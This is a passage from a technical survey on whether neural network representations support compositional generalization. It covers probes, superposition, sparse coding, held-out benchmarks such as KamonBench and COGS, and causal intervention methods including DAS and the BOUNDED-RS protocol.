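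They call the first a memorization leak. It occurs when the readout fits the training data partly through the conjunctive terms, which then go missing on new pairs. They derive its size for a task in which every item has a hidden number and the model must output the sum of two items' numbers. Training contains every pair in which at least one item comes from a chosen set of *p* items, and both the chosen numbers and the full list average zero. Let *s* be the share of the representation that encodes each single component, with the remaining 1 − 2*s* encoding the pairing. On held-out pairs, the model outputs the correct sum multiplied by

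*m* = *ps* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*s*)

If the pairing takes up nothing, *s* is one half and *m* is 1. With *s* = 0.4 and only one chosen item, *m* is 2/3, so the model outputs about 4.7 for 3 + 4. With three chosen items, it outputs 6. The result is the same whether the held-out numbers lie inside or outside the range of the chosen ones.

The other is a shortcut bias, which can turn correct answers into wrong ones. In the paper's example, each input has a context and two features. The first feature decides whether the answer is category 1 or 2 in context 1, and the second feature decides it in context 2. The hardest version leaves out every input whose first feature indicates category 2 and whose second indicates category 1. Among the remaining inputs, the answer is category 1 two thirds of the time in context 1, and category 2 two thirds of the time in context 2. A readout can get two thirds of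 the training data right from the context alone and memorise the rest. On the held-out inputs, relying on the context alone always gives the wrong category. Kernel models got either all or none of these inputs right, depending on how strongly the representation encoded pairs of components compared with single ones.

Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained three kinds of image classifier (convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers) from scratch on pictures of digits or objects placed side by side. These networks learn their own representations, so the theorem does not strictly cover them, but much of their behaviour matched it. Their sums on held-out pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor. In the convolutional networks, placing the digits closer together made the representation more conjunctive and shrank the sums further. All three kinds of network did worse than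 chance on the hardest context task, but better than chance on easier versions that left out fewer combinations. The theory also predicted no difference between held-out numbers inside and outside the training range, but with the largest training set, the networks' sums shrank more for numbers outside that range. Lippl and Stachenfeld have not tested the theory on large language models, whose activations may not have the regular similarities it assumes.

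### When transfer requires linear, orthogonal factors

At *k* = 0.5 the four-coordinate readout transfers, but its output on the held-out combination is weaker than on the others. Ruling this out as well leads to a much stricter result by Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They set three conditions for a frozen encoder with a linear readout:

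- Divisibility: some point in the activation space yields each possible combination of concept values.
- Transferability: a readout trained on any permitted training set classifies every combination correctly.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted training sets assign the same probabilities to the same input.

The theorem covers concepts with two values each and readouts fitted by gradient descent on the logistic loss. A permitted training set contains either half of all combinations plus one, or a starting combination plus those that differ from it in exactly one concept. For two concepts, both rules give three of the four combinations, as in the example.

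If all three conditions hold, the activation for any combination is a sum of one vector per concept, and the change caused by switching one concept is orthogonal to the change caused by switching any other. Conversely, an encoder with this geometry meets all three conditions.

The proof starts from the fact that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. Stability requires every training combination to lie at the edge of that gap, so a concept's score stays the same when the other concepts change. Switching a concept then moves the activation by a fixed amount in the direction of that concept's readout weights. This move doesn't change the other concepts' scores, so it must be orthogonal to their readout weights.

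With *k* = 0.5, the four-coordinate code transfers because the sign is right whichever of the four combinations is missing from the training set. The code has a conjunctive component, so it is not a sum of one vector for *a* and one for *b*. The theorem assumes stability and does not apply here, because the output for a combination has size 1 when the combination is in the training set and 0.43 when it isn't. Linear, orthogonal factors are necessary for transfer that is the same from every training set, but a probe can classify new pairings correctly without them. Uselis and colleagues describe stability as an idealisation and expect it to hold only approximately in practice.

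They also show that linear readouts for every combination need at least as many activation dimensions as there are concepts, no matter how many values each concept has. When there are many concepts relative to the available dimensions, each concept's values must lie close to a single line.

To see how close real encoders come, they tested pretrained vision models from the CLIP, DINO and SigLIP families. SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from captioned images. For each value of a concept, such as a colour or a shape, they averaged the activations of all images with that value. They then measured how much of each activation the sum of these averages explains. Unlike the reverse *R*² of Kutluozen and colleagues, this measure first discards everything outside the directions that the concept probes use, then rescales the rest so that a few strong directions don't dominate.

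The sums explained between 0.4 and 0.6 of the variance on three sets of computer-made or controlled images, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The directions for different concepts were close to orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in a randomly initialised encoder. The pretrained models thus have part of the predicted geometry, but much of their variance remains unexplained.

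Uselis and colleagues next fitted linear probes on 10% of all concept combinations and tested them on another 10%. The probes were more accurate on the unseen combinations in models whose activations were closer to a sum of factors. This held on all three datasets and across a wide range of training-set sizes. The result fits the theory, but comparing pretrained models can't isolate the cause, since better training could improve both measures independently.

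The probes test whether a readout transfers, but they don't show whether the models themselves use the factors. CLIP-style models can also classify an image without a fitted probe, by comparing it with the text encoder's vectors for captions such as "a photo of a cat". Testing these classifiers comes somewhat closer to testing a model's own behaviour, and the same correlation appeared on the two datasets where they were tested.

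### Exclusive-or features in language models

The exclusive-or of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. In the four-coordinate code, it corresponds to the third coordinate, *ab*, which is −1 exactly when *a* and *b* differ. Without that coordinate, a linear readout could not recover the exclusive-or, because no weighted sum of *a* and *b* separates matching signs from opposite ones.

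It is therefore surprising that linear probes on language models can read the exclusive-or of unrelated features. Informal experiments on a frozen LLaMA-2-13B, Meta's language model, used true and false statements about the location of cities. Each statement had a negated version, and either "Alice:" or "Bob:" came before both. Probes on the activation at the final full stop could detect, with nearly perfect accuracy, whether exactly one of "begins with Alice" and "contains a negation" was true. They could still do so after the experimenter split the statements into negated and non-negated groups and subtracted each group's average activation, so that a linear probe could no longer detect the negation itself. The model has no obvious need for this combination. However, the effect may vary between models and features. A similar test on another model, using names and the sentiment of product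 reviews, reached over 90% accuracy on each separate feature but no more than 75% on their exclusive-or.

If such features are common and strong, linear probes should transfer much worse than they do. Suppose an experimenter fits a probe for *a* on data where *b* is always +1. In the four-coordinate code, *a* and *ab* are then identical throughout training. The smallest-norm readout divides its weight between them, in the proportions 1 to *k*, and puts none on *b* or the constant. When *b* switches to −1, the *ab* part changes sign and works against the *a* part. The output becomes

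*a* · (1 − *k*²)/(1 + *k*²)

At *k* = 1 the two parts cancel and the probe's output gives no information. This can happen even when *a* and *b* are uncorrelated. Any property that is constant in the training data and different in the test data could cause it, such as "is about films" when a probe for sentiment moves from film reviews to product reviews. Yet probes often transfer between such datasets, though their accuracy falls gradually as the data become less alike. In the LLaMA experiments, a probe for truth trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but it transferred much less well from affirmative to negated statements.

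The number of exclusive-ors also grows too fast for the model to give each one its own orthogonal direction. Three features have four exclusive-ors, counting the one that involves all three, and twenty features have more than a million. An activation in LLaMA-2-13B has only 5,120 entries, which allows at most 5,120 orthogonal directions.

The findings can be reconciled if the exclusive-or directions exist but are weak, so that *k* is well below 1. At *k* = 0.5 the formula gives 0.6 of the full output, and the probe transfers. The LLaMA activations offer some support for this. The name and the negation appeared among the three directions along which the activations varied most, while their exclusive-or appeared only from about the sixth direction onwards. Weak directions would explain why probes transfer despite the exclusive-ors, but not why the model has them.

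Readable variables could arise by chance because the network is large. Such a network passes its features through many nonlinear steps, so some direction may track almost any function of them, much as random features make variables readable in an untrained network. To test this, the experimenter shuffled the weights within each part of LLaMA-2-13B and repeated the probing. The result was evidence against randomness as the whole explanation, at least for networks with weights of this kind.

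A more promising idea is that readable exclusive-ors are a by-product of useful computation. If features take the values 0 and 1, the exclusive-or equals *a* + *b* − 2(*a* and *b*), so a probe that can read "*a* and *b*" can also read the exclusive-or. Some conjunctions are useful to compute, such as the first name Michael with the surname Jordan, which together identify a particular person. For an arbitrary pair such as Alice and negation, the probe might add up weak signals from many features that happen to correlate with the conjunction, but it is not obvious that there would be enough of these features to make the probe nearly perfect.

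Interference could produce the same effect without any useful conjunction. Attention heads move information between tokens, and if some of them contribute to both features, the vector for *a* may differ slightly when *b* is present. In a high-dimensional space, a small but consistent difference is enough for a probe to read the exclusive-or. If so, the exclusive-or should be readable only by a narrow margin, which is consistent with its low variance.

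The model might also compute many such combinations early because later layers could need any of them. This would give later layers access to every logical function of two features, but it would take up a lot of capacity. This account also doesn't explain what would stop the model from computing exclusive-ors of exclusive-ors. None of these accounts is clearly better supported than the others, and more than one may be true.

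Training a probe for roles on sentences that all share some property is therefore risky, even when that property is unrelated to the roles. If every training sentence is in the active voice, part of the probe's weight may go to a direction that reverses in the passive.

### Superposition

Conjunctive components are not the only obstacle to transfer. A linear readout can fail on new combinations even when the activation is a plain sum of features, if there are more features than dimensions. This is called superposition. In symbols,

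*h* = *Wz*

where *z* lists the values of all the features and each column of *W* is the direction of one feature. With more columns than rows, the directions cannot all be orthogonal, and many different lists *z* give the same activation. The activation still determines the features if only a few are active at a time and the directions are suitably spread out.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes linearly represented features from linearly accessible ones. A feature is linearly represented if it adds its own direction to the activation, and linearly accessible if a weighted sum of the activation's entries returns it. Under superposition, a feature can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible.

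They demonstrate this with three features in a two-dimensional activation. Each feature ranges from 0 to 1 and at most two are active. The task is to tell whether *z*₁ is above one half. Training covers the pairs (*z*₁, *z*₂) and (*z*₂, *z*₃), and the test uses (*z*₁, *z*₃). The arithmetic is simplest when the three directions are 120 degrees apart and the first is twice as long as the others:

*h* = (2*z*₁ − *z*₂/2 − *z*₃/2, (√3/2)(*z*₂ − *z*₃))

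A readout that is exact on the first training pair must not depend on *z*₂. Up to scale, the only weighted sum of the two coordinates that meets this condition is the first coordinate plus 1/√3 times the second, which equals 2*z*₁ − *z*₃. The classifier therefore outputs "above one half" when 2*z*₁ − *z*₃ is greater than 1. On the first training pair *z*₃ is zero, so the output is always right. On the other training pair *z*₁ is zero, and the classifier correctly never outputs "above". When *z*₁ and *z*₃ are active together, however, it outputs "above" only if *z*₁ exceeds (1 + *z*₃)/2, so it is wrong in a quarter of these cases. Barin Pacela and colleagues' general formula also gives 75% accuracy for these angles.

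Here no linear readout is correct on all three pairs, whereas in the four-coordinate example a correct readout existed but fitting did not produce it. A nonlinear method can still solve the problem because each pair of features occupies its own sector of the plane. It can identify the two active features from the sector, then solve for their values.

For a million features with 100 active at once, Barin Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical language-model activation has about 4,096, which by these estimates is enough for nonlinear recovery but not linear recovery. The estimates come from two theoretical bounds with their unknown constants set to 1, so they show how the requirements grow, not where the limit lies in an actual model. They also apply to recovering all the features at once, and a few important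 ones might be easy to read even if most are not.

### Sparse autoencoders and sparse coding

Two nonlinear methods try to recover the list *z*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature values, most of them zero, in a single pass. Its decoder holds a dictionary, which is its estimate of the feature directions in *W*. Sparse coding also uses a dictionary but has no trained encoder. For each activation it searches for the *z* that minimises

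½‖*h* − *Wz*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of the activation. The second penalises the total size of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. Because the search starts over for each activation, it does not rely on which features occurred together in training, although the dictionary still has to be learned from training data.

Barin Pacela and colleagues compared these methods with linear probes on synthetic data, where they knew the true features and directions. The first feature occurred only with features from the first half of the list in training, and only with features from the second half in the test. For each method, a logistic classifier used its output to predict whether the first feature was above one half. The linear probe used the activations directly. They also ran the methods on two frozen language models, with ordinary text-classification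 tasks and no held-out combinations. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the sparse coding results use a learned dictionary.

| Data | Combinations in the test | Linear probe | Sparse autoencoder | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, up to 500 features | held out | 83 | no consistent gain over the probe | 92 |
| Synthetic, 100 features, at least 1,000 training examples | held out | 68 | below the probe | 88 |
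| Pythia-70M | familiar | 92.21 | 92.21 | 92.38 |
| Gemma-2-2B | familiar | 95.62 | 94.63 | 95.79 |

Sparse coding with the true dictionary reached about 97% on held-out combinations even with 10,000 features, so the information was present in the activations. With a learned dictionary, sparse coding lost its advantage on the larger problems and fell behind the linear probe. At 5,000 features, the learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

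High accuracy on one label can also hide how little a method recovers overall. With 10,000 features, a linear regression trained to predict all of them produced values whose average correlation with the true ones was only about 0.07. The linear probe was still fairly accurate on the single label it was trained for, because it needed only one usable direction.

More training data helped sparse coding much more than it helped the autoencoders. In the problem with 100 features, increasing the examples from 100 to 1,000 raised the correlation between recovered and true features from about 0.5 to 0.98 for sparse coding. Two types of autoencoder levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, and a third got worse.

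It is less clear why the autoencoders fail. The proceedings abstract of *Stop Probing, Start Coding* attributes the failure to the single-pass encoder and reports that searching afresh for each activation helps substantially, even with the autoencoder's own dictionary. The updated full text attributes it to the dictionary instead. In its main experiment on this, replacing the encoder with a search brought no meaningful improvement because many of the dictionary's directions were wrong. Yet an appendix reports consistent gains from the same replacement, especially on held-out combinations. The results consistently show that sparse coding does very well when its dictionary is right, but they do not show how much of the autoencoders' error comes from the encoder and how much from the dictionary.

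The language-model results are weak evidence about composition. Sparse coding beat the linear probe by less than 0.2 points on both models, and every test used familiar kinds of text. Barin Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language, so they could not check whether the large differences on synthetic data also occur in natural language. The synthetic directions were also random, whereas a trained model may arrange its directions so that features that often occur together interfere less.

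## How to test the gap on a frozen model

Holding out a combination is easy with synthetic features because the experimenter creates all the features. With a trained model and realistic inputs, the experimenter has to decide which combinations to hold out and whether they must be new to the model or only to the probe. A separate test has to show whether the model uses the information the probe recovers.

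### Choosing the split

To test transfer, an experimenter has to divide the pairings of name and role between the training and test sets, as the grid does. Every sentence in which Jun borrows goes into the test set, whatever the object and word order. Sentences with Jun in other roles and sentences with other borrowers stay in training, because otherwise a failure could just mean that the probe had no examples of Jun or of borrowers. If the lending sentences are divided at random, almost every pairing lands in both sets, and the test measures only recovery.

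The random split remains useful as a comparison. In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) ran both kinds of test on small transformers and LSTMs trained from scratch to turn English sentences into logical forms. In one of their 21 test cases, "hedgehog" appeared in training only as a subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake") and in the test as an object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Mean accuracy was 96–99% on the random test set and 16–35% on the held-out cases. Without the random-test result, the low held-out accuracy could mean that the models had never learned the task.

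New pairings do not account for all of that drop. Some held-out cases had clauses nested more deeply than in any training sentence, and the models did worse on new structures than on new pairings of word and role. "Hedgehog" also appeared in only one training sentence, so the test combined a new pairing with a rare word. Results from runs that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points, so a single run is weak evidence.

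The number of combinations in training also matters. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization? (2025)* fitted nonlinear probes on pretrained vision models and tested them on unseen combinations. Every model improved as the training combinations became more diverse, so a single split gives only one point on a curve. Uselis and colleagues measured most of such a curve by training the probe on between 0.1% and 99.9% of all combinations. The total number of training examples should stay fixed as combinations are removed, or the probe may get worse just because it has less data. Which combinations are missing also matters, as in Lippl and Stachenfeld's context task.

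A test on a held-out split still needs an untrained baseline. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, a probe on a network with random weights did worse than one on the trained network on test data from outside the training distribution, but with enough random features it did nearly as well.

### What counts as unseen

With a frozen model, an "unseen" combination is usually one the probe wasn't trained on, which is enough for testing whether a readout transfers. When the model learns the task from worked examples in its prompt, as Lake and Baroni's network did, "unseen" can mean that the combination was missing from those examples. In the strictest sense, the combination was missing from all of the model's training data. Showing that the model itself composes requires this strictest sense, because the model could otherwise have stored the pairing separately.

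In *KamonBench*, Sproat and Peluchetti (2026) could not check this for proprietary models, which may have been trained on web data about Japanese family crests, the benchmark's subject. They generated new crests and gave two such models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, five labelled examples followed by 20 crests to describe. Claude got none exactly right and GPT got one. This failure is informative even though the models' training data are unknown, because earlier exposure to crests could only have helped, whereas a success would have been ambiguous because it could have come from that exposure.

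One remedy is to invent words. Kim and Linzen give the example of someone who learns that "I floosed the cat" means "I fed the cat twice" and can immediately understand "The cat was floosed". They also cite an experiment in which children just under three produced passives of an invented verb that they had heard only in the active. The same design should work on a language model, since no training text can have contained a verb made up for the test. However, a new verb doesn't guarantee a new combination of meaning and structure. A language model splits an unfamiliar word into familiar pieces, and it may treat "floosed" as a substitute for "fed", which it has seen in the passive many times.

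Another remedy is to search the training text, which is public for some open models, including OLMo. A search can show that a pairing occurred, but finding no match is much weaker evidence that it didn't. A search for "Jun borrowed" would miss "Jun took Tom's bicycle for the week" and "he borrowed it" where "he" refers to Jun. Counts can still be useful for comparing common pairings with rare ones. If accuracy depends heavily on how often a pairing occurs, the model is probably relying on having been trained on it.

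If a model is trained from scratch, as in COGS, the experimenter knows which combinations its training data contain. But the results apply to small models. Kim and Linzen's transformer had 9.5 million parameters, and a much larger model trained on ordinary text may handle the same pairing differently. If a pretrained model is fine-tuned instead, the experimenter knows which combinations are in the fine-tuning data but not which were in the pretraining data.

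### Held-out probing on family crests

KamonBench tests probes on combinations that are new to both the probe and the network. Each of its 20,000 artificial crests combines a motif, such as a crab, with a modifier, such as stacking three copies, and usually a container, such as a circle. There are 3,513 motifs, 36 containers and six modifier values, one of which leaves the motif unchanged. Sproat and Peluchetti trained image networks to output a code for each crest's parts. They then froze the networks and fitted a separate linear probe for each part.

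Probes for the container and the modifier were at least 98% accurate on all three networks. The motif was harder to recover, especially when the test crest paired it with a container or modifier it had never appeared with in training. The table gives motif-probe accuracy in per cent. ViT is a vision transformer. The two VGG networks use an older convolutional design, one with learned masks that direct each output to part of the image and one without.

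| Network | Container-motif pairing absent from training | Same pairing present | Modifier-motif pairing absent from training | Same pairing present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 70.2 | 97.1 | 55.4 | 87.3 |
| VGG with masks | 51.9 | 63.8 | 9.1 | 75.3 |
| VGG without masks | 36.6 | 53.5 | 9.9 | 54.8 |

These figures come from splitting an ordinary random test set after the fact, which works here because there are so many possible crests that most test crests contain a new pairing. But the training set averages fewer than five crests per motif, so a motif that lacks a particular pairing is likely to be rare, and some of the drop may reflect that rarity rather than the new pairing.

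Sproat and Peluchetti also built controlled splits to test the networks' own output. In these splits, every motif and modifier from a held-out pairing still appears in training with other partners. When they held out pairings of modifier and motif, the share of fully correct outputs fell from 94% to 90% for the ViT, from 82% to 59% for the VGG with masks and from 73% to 33% for the VGG without them. For Qwen3-VL-4B, a pretrained vision-language model that they fine-tuned on the crests, it fell from 55% to 28%.

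The probe's accuracy was a poor guide to the ViT's accuracy. On the ordinary test set, the ViT named the motif correctly in 95% of its outputs, while the probe on its activations was correct 78% of the time. The probe used the average of the activations across the image, but the part of the network that produces the output can use each activation separately and combine them nonlinearly. A drop in the probe's accuracy on new pairings therefore doesn't show that the accuracy of the model's output will drop by as much.

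Success on new pairings also doesn't carry over to other kinds of novelty. The same ViT got 94% of a matched set of artificial crests right but none of 114 real ones, most of which came from historical prints.

### Leaving out one cell at a time

In KamonBench, the networks were trained on the task. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Support×Operation Factorization*, instead used frozen pretrained vision encoders, so the held-out combinations were new only to the readout. They edited one region of each image (floor, wall or object) by changing its hue, inverting its colours or adding stripes, which gives nine combinations of region and edit. The readout received the difference between the activations for the edited and original images and had to identify both the region and the edit.

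They held out one cell, such as stripes on the wall, trained the readout on the other eight and tested it on the missing one. They repeated this for every cell and averaged the results over ten random seeds. Rotating the held-out cell keeps a conclusion from depending on one easy combination, and it can also reveal failures that an average would hide.

On computer-drawn rooms, a two-layer probe on DINOv3 activations identified the held-out cell in 5.6% of cases, below the 11.1% expected from guessing. An attention probe reached 16.0%. Both were trained with separate labels for region and edit, which gave them enough information to identify the held-out cell. The first probe's below-chance score suggests that it had learned to rule that cell out, much as a probe that detects only names would rule out Jun as borrower.

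Wang and colleagues' own readout has the grid built into it. It scores region *s* and edit *o* by

*E*(*s*, *o*) = *A*(*s*) · *π*(*o* | *s*)

where *A*(*s*) measures how much the activations changed in region *s*, and *π*(*o* | *s*) is the estimated probability that edit *o* caused the change there. The same small network estimates this probability for every region, so what it learns about stripes on the floor can apply to stripes on the wall. This readout identified the held-out cell in 87.4% of cases. Without being told how the eight training cells fit into the grid, it still reached 76.9%.

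The contrast with the ordinary probes shows that the information was in the activations and that the form of the readout determined whether it transferred. But a readout built to compose may do well on almost any features, which makes it harder to tell how much of the result is due to the pretrained model. On edited photographs, the structured readout scored 79.9% with DINOv3, 57.3% with an untrained vision transformer and 50.3% with raw pixels. Pretraining raised the score, but the readout achieved more than half of it without pretraining.

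On scenes from a different renderer, MuJoCo, the structured readout scored only 45.2%. It identified stripes almost perfectly in every region but scored between 9% and 28% on changes of hue. Wang and colleagues suggest that MuJoCo's changes to an object's material leave less distinctive traces in the activations than stripes painted onto the finished image. A second encoder failed in the same way.

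They also found a scoring error that could affect other studies. A readout that has to infer the grid has unlabelled slots, so the experimenter must decide afterwards which slot stands for which edit. If the experimenter matches each edit to its strongest slot, two edits can share a slot and both count as correct, although the readout does not distinguish them. Wang and colleagues call this operation laundering. On the MuJoCo scenes, accuracy was 79.0% when edits could share slots and 56.9% when each edit needed its own.

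### Editing the variable

None of these tests shows whether a model uses the variable to produce its output. That takes an intervention.

An interchange intervention replaces part of one input's activation with the matching part from another input. Suppose Jun is the owner in the target sentence and the lender in the source sentence. The experimenter runs the model on both, copies the part of Jun's activation thought to encode the role from the source into the target, and completes the target run. If the model uses that part to determine Jun's role, it should answer that Jun was the lender.

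The role part need not correspond to particular entries of the activation, so the experimenter first needs an invertible matrix *R* that collects it into a few coordinates. A matrix *D* with ones on the diagonal for those coordinates and zeros elsewhere then selects them. The edited activation is

*ĥ* = *R*⁻¹[(*I* − *D*)*Rh*(target) + *DRh*(source)]

where *I* is the identity matrix. A common way to find *R* is distributed alignment search (DAS). It leaves the model's weights fixed and adjusts *R* by gradient descent until the swaps produce the predicted answers as often as possible. Since *R* is itself fitted to data, it can fail on new combinations just as a probe can. To test use on the grid's diagonal, an experimenter should therefore fit *R* on the twelve training pairings and make the swaps on the other four.

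Removal tests whether the model can still do the task without the variable. In the simplest case, a single direction encodes the variable. If *u* is a unit vector in that direction, the experimenter replaces *h* with *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u*, which has no component along *u*. Elazar and colleagues (2021) called this approach amnesic probing. Almost any damage to an activation can make a model worse, so the experimenter also has to remove something unrelated of similar size and check that the first removal harms answers about roles more than the second does.

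A repair takes the part of the activation that encodes the role from a sentence the model handles correctly and inserts it into a sentence with the same meaning that the model gets wrong. If the repair works, the later layers can use the role when they receive it, so the fault lies in how the earlier layers encode the difficult sentence. This test also needs controls, because an activation from an easy sentence may help for reasons unrelated to roles.

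### How an intervention can mislead

All three methods can put the model into a state that no input produces. This can happen with the four-coordinate code (*a*, *b*, *k*·*ab*, 1). When both factors are +1, the activation is (1, 1, *k*, 1). Replacing the first coordinate with −1 to switch *a* gives (−1, 1, *k*, 1), but the model's own activation for *a* = −1 and *b* = +1 is (−1, 1, −*k*, 1). Later layers that respond to the third coordinate would receive a value that is inconsistent with the other two. Copying the third coordinate from the model's own activation as well fixes this, but the result is identical to that activation, so the swap no longer isolates *a*.

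Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that combining parts of natural activations can produce an unnatural one even without a conjunctive component. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius *r* around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc, about 1.41*r* from the centre. The same can happen with any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They also tested three common methods, including a version of DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

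Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix *W*, adding a vector *v* with *Wv* = 0 doesn't change that layer's result. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious when it activates a pathway that the model doesn't use on natural inputs. The edited model may then give exactly the predicted answer through that pathway.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether experimenters can catch these cases by checking how far an edited activation lies from natural ones. They planted hidden pathways in four pretrained language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every prompt in the benchmark, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen could also switch the pathways off to see whether a particular intervention had depended on them.

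One of Liu and Chen's tasks was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Among interventions that produced the intended pronoun, two standard measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at detecting those that had worked through a planted pathway. They scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The misleading interventions were often closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the answer through a hidden pathway, while a genuine change often takes a larger edit.

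DAS made the problem worse because it searches for any edit that changes the answer. When DAS was trained on models with pathways that drove individual neurons outside their normal range, between 81% and 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising DAS for unusual activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%.

A better check is Liu and Chen's method, which holds every neuron in later layers within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 at detecting pathways that push single neurons out of range. But on the three larger models it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 when each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual. A refinement helped on only some models and tasks.

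Liu and Chen then applied this check to the original models, without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. This is somewhat reassuring, but the same check detected no more than 2.6% of the planted pathways that worked through unusual combinations, so it would probably miss any natural ones of that kind. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, when they prevented DAS from using the direction it had originally found and the strongest directions of variation, about 30% of its remaining successes on subject-verb agreement relied on out-of-range neurons.

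### BOUNDED-RS

In *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, Cao and Wang (2026) combine these tests into BOUNDED-RS, a procedure with rules fixed in advance. It takes a proposed explanation of a model's systematic behaviour, such as "the model keeps track of who fills which role", and returns one of four verdicts. *Unsupported* means the tests gave no good evidence for the proposed representation or its use. *Present-only* means a readout can recover the representation, but the interventions do not show that the model uses it. *Causal-use* requires recovery, interventions that work better than their controls, and checks that those interventions are valid. *Undetermined* means evidence is missing, the validity checks conflict, or the two best-supported verdicts have scores that are too close.

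The test uses 96 matched sets of seven short synthetic sentences, or 672 sentences. The model must turn each sentence into a logical form that names the action, the agent, the person acted on (the theme) and a modifier for each, such as "brisk" or "careful". Every set starts with a simple active sentence. A second sentence expresses the same meaning in a construction that may be harder. Four more change who fills these roles: one replaces the agent, one replaces the theme, one replaces both, and one swaps the two. The seventh swaps the agent's and theme's modifiers. Because each change is specific, the experimenter knows exactly which answer an interchange or a repair should produce.

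The sets vary in voice, active or passive, and in whether they contain a relative clause. Cao and Wang fine-tuned T5-small, a pretrained model that turns one text into another, on 64 sets covering three of the four combinations. They held out 26 other sets of those three kinds and all six sets that combine passive voice with a relative clause. The model got every held-out sentence exactly right. However, T5's pretraining text will have contained passives with relative clauses, so the combination was missing only from the fine-tuning data.

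To set the boundaries between verdicts, they ran the tests on models built to deserve a particular verdict. For *Causal-use*, they fine-tuned the model normally. For *Present-only*, they weakened the link through which T5's output half, the decoder, reads the encoder's activations, which leaves the role information in place but makes it harder to use. For *Unsupported*, they trained on scrambled answers or on very little data. A measurement *x* with boundary *τ* and scale *s* then contributes a score of

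1 / (1 + exp(−(*x* − *τ*)/*s*))

which is 0.5 at the boundary. For measurements that should be low, the sign is reversed. The model's own accuracy carries about 4% of the weight, so good behaviour alone cannot earn *Causal-use*.

Cao and Wang trace one set through the role-binding tests. The fine-tuned model in this example got six of the seven sentences exactly right.

| Measurement on one matched set | Result | Boundary |
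|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the role readout | 0.938 | 0.914 |
| Role readout compared with a readout of word position | 0.071 | −0.086 |
| Interchange effect minus the strongest control | 0.512 − 0.181 = 0.331 | 0.245 |
| Damage from removing the role signal | 0.276 | control: 0.058 |
| Repair effect minus the strongest control | 0.464 − 0.161 = 0.303 | 0.245 |
| Share of interventions that pass the check for natural states | 0.714 | 0.60 |
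| Share of effects on the sentences where they should occur | 0.571 | 0.50 |
| Share of the required evidence available | 0.857 | 0.80 |

With a scale of 0.05, the interchange advantage of 0.331 gives a score of about 0.85. The controls include swapping the wrong role and swapping shuffled signals, so the advantage measures what the correct role adds beyond a general disturbance. Every measurement passes and the verdict is *Causal-use*. However, the boundary for word position is negative, so a role readout can pass even if position is slightly easier to read than role.

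Over all the sets, the first T5-small training run had an interchange advantage of 0.337 (95% interval 0.301 to 0.371), above the boundary of 0.245. It also passed the removal and repair tests, so the verdict was again *Causal-use*. Four more training runs gave the same verdict, as did all 487 alternative settings of the rules that still classified the calibration models correctly. Three runs of the larger T5-base also gave *Causal-use*. On part of SLOG, another synthetic benchmark, two of three runs gave *Causal-use* and the third gave *Undetermined*.

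This is good evidence that recovery, use and correct output occur together in these models. It is weaker evidence that the role signal is responsible for them on the new combination, because only six of the 96 sets use that construction and the 0.337 is calculated over all 96. About 27% of the interventions also failed the check for natural states. Liu and Chen's results are a reason for caution about the interventions that passed, at least if the check looks only at the edited activation.

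Cao and Wang also tested a rival explanation, that the model relies on relations spread across its activations instead of a signal for each role. None of the 36 candidate structures passed, so they judged the explanation *Unsupported*, but only for the structures they searched for. Two of the three types of candidate were too unstable to reach the decisive test, and the detectors for all three failed a separate reliability check on trained models.

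The clearest argument for using the full protocol comes from 41 test cases that Cao and Wang constructed so that they knew the correct answers. The model used the variable in 7 of these cases and not in the other 34. Cao and Wang applied three rules to the same evidence.

| Rule for concluding that the model uses the variable | False claims among the 34 unused cases | Real cases found |
|---|---|---|
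| A readout can recover it | 13 | 7 of 7 |
| An intervention works, without validity checks | 7 | 7 of 7 |
| The full protocol returns *Causal-use* | 1 | 7 of 7 |

Assuming that the model uses any variable that can be recovered from it was therefore wrong for 38% of the unused variables, and relying on unchecked interventions was wrong for 21%. The full protocol had a lower error rate, but it gave no verdict on 6 of the 41 cases. These rates depend on how Cao and Wang built the cases, so they are not estimates of how often published claims are wrong.

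The evidence covers only fine-tuned T5 models and synthetic sentences, and Cao and Wang have not tried the protocol on a large language model. The protocol can test only explanations that someone has proposed, so it won't reveal an unexpected mechanism. It is least reliable when a variable is present but unused. On new control models, it correctly identified one of two such cases for role binding and one of three for the rival explanation. It labelled the missed role-binding case *Causal-use*, which is the mistake it is meant to prevent.

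## Evidence that models bind roles and fillers systematically

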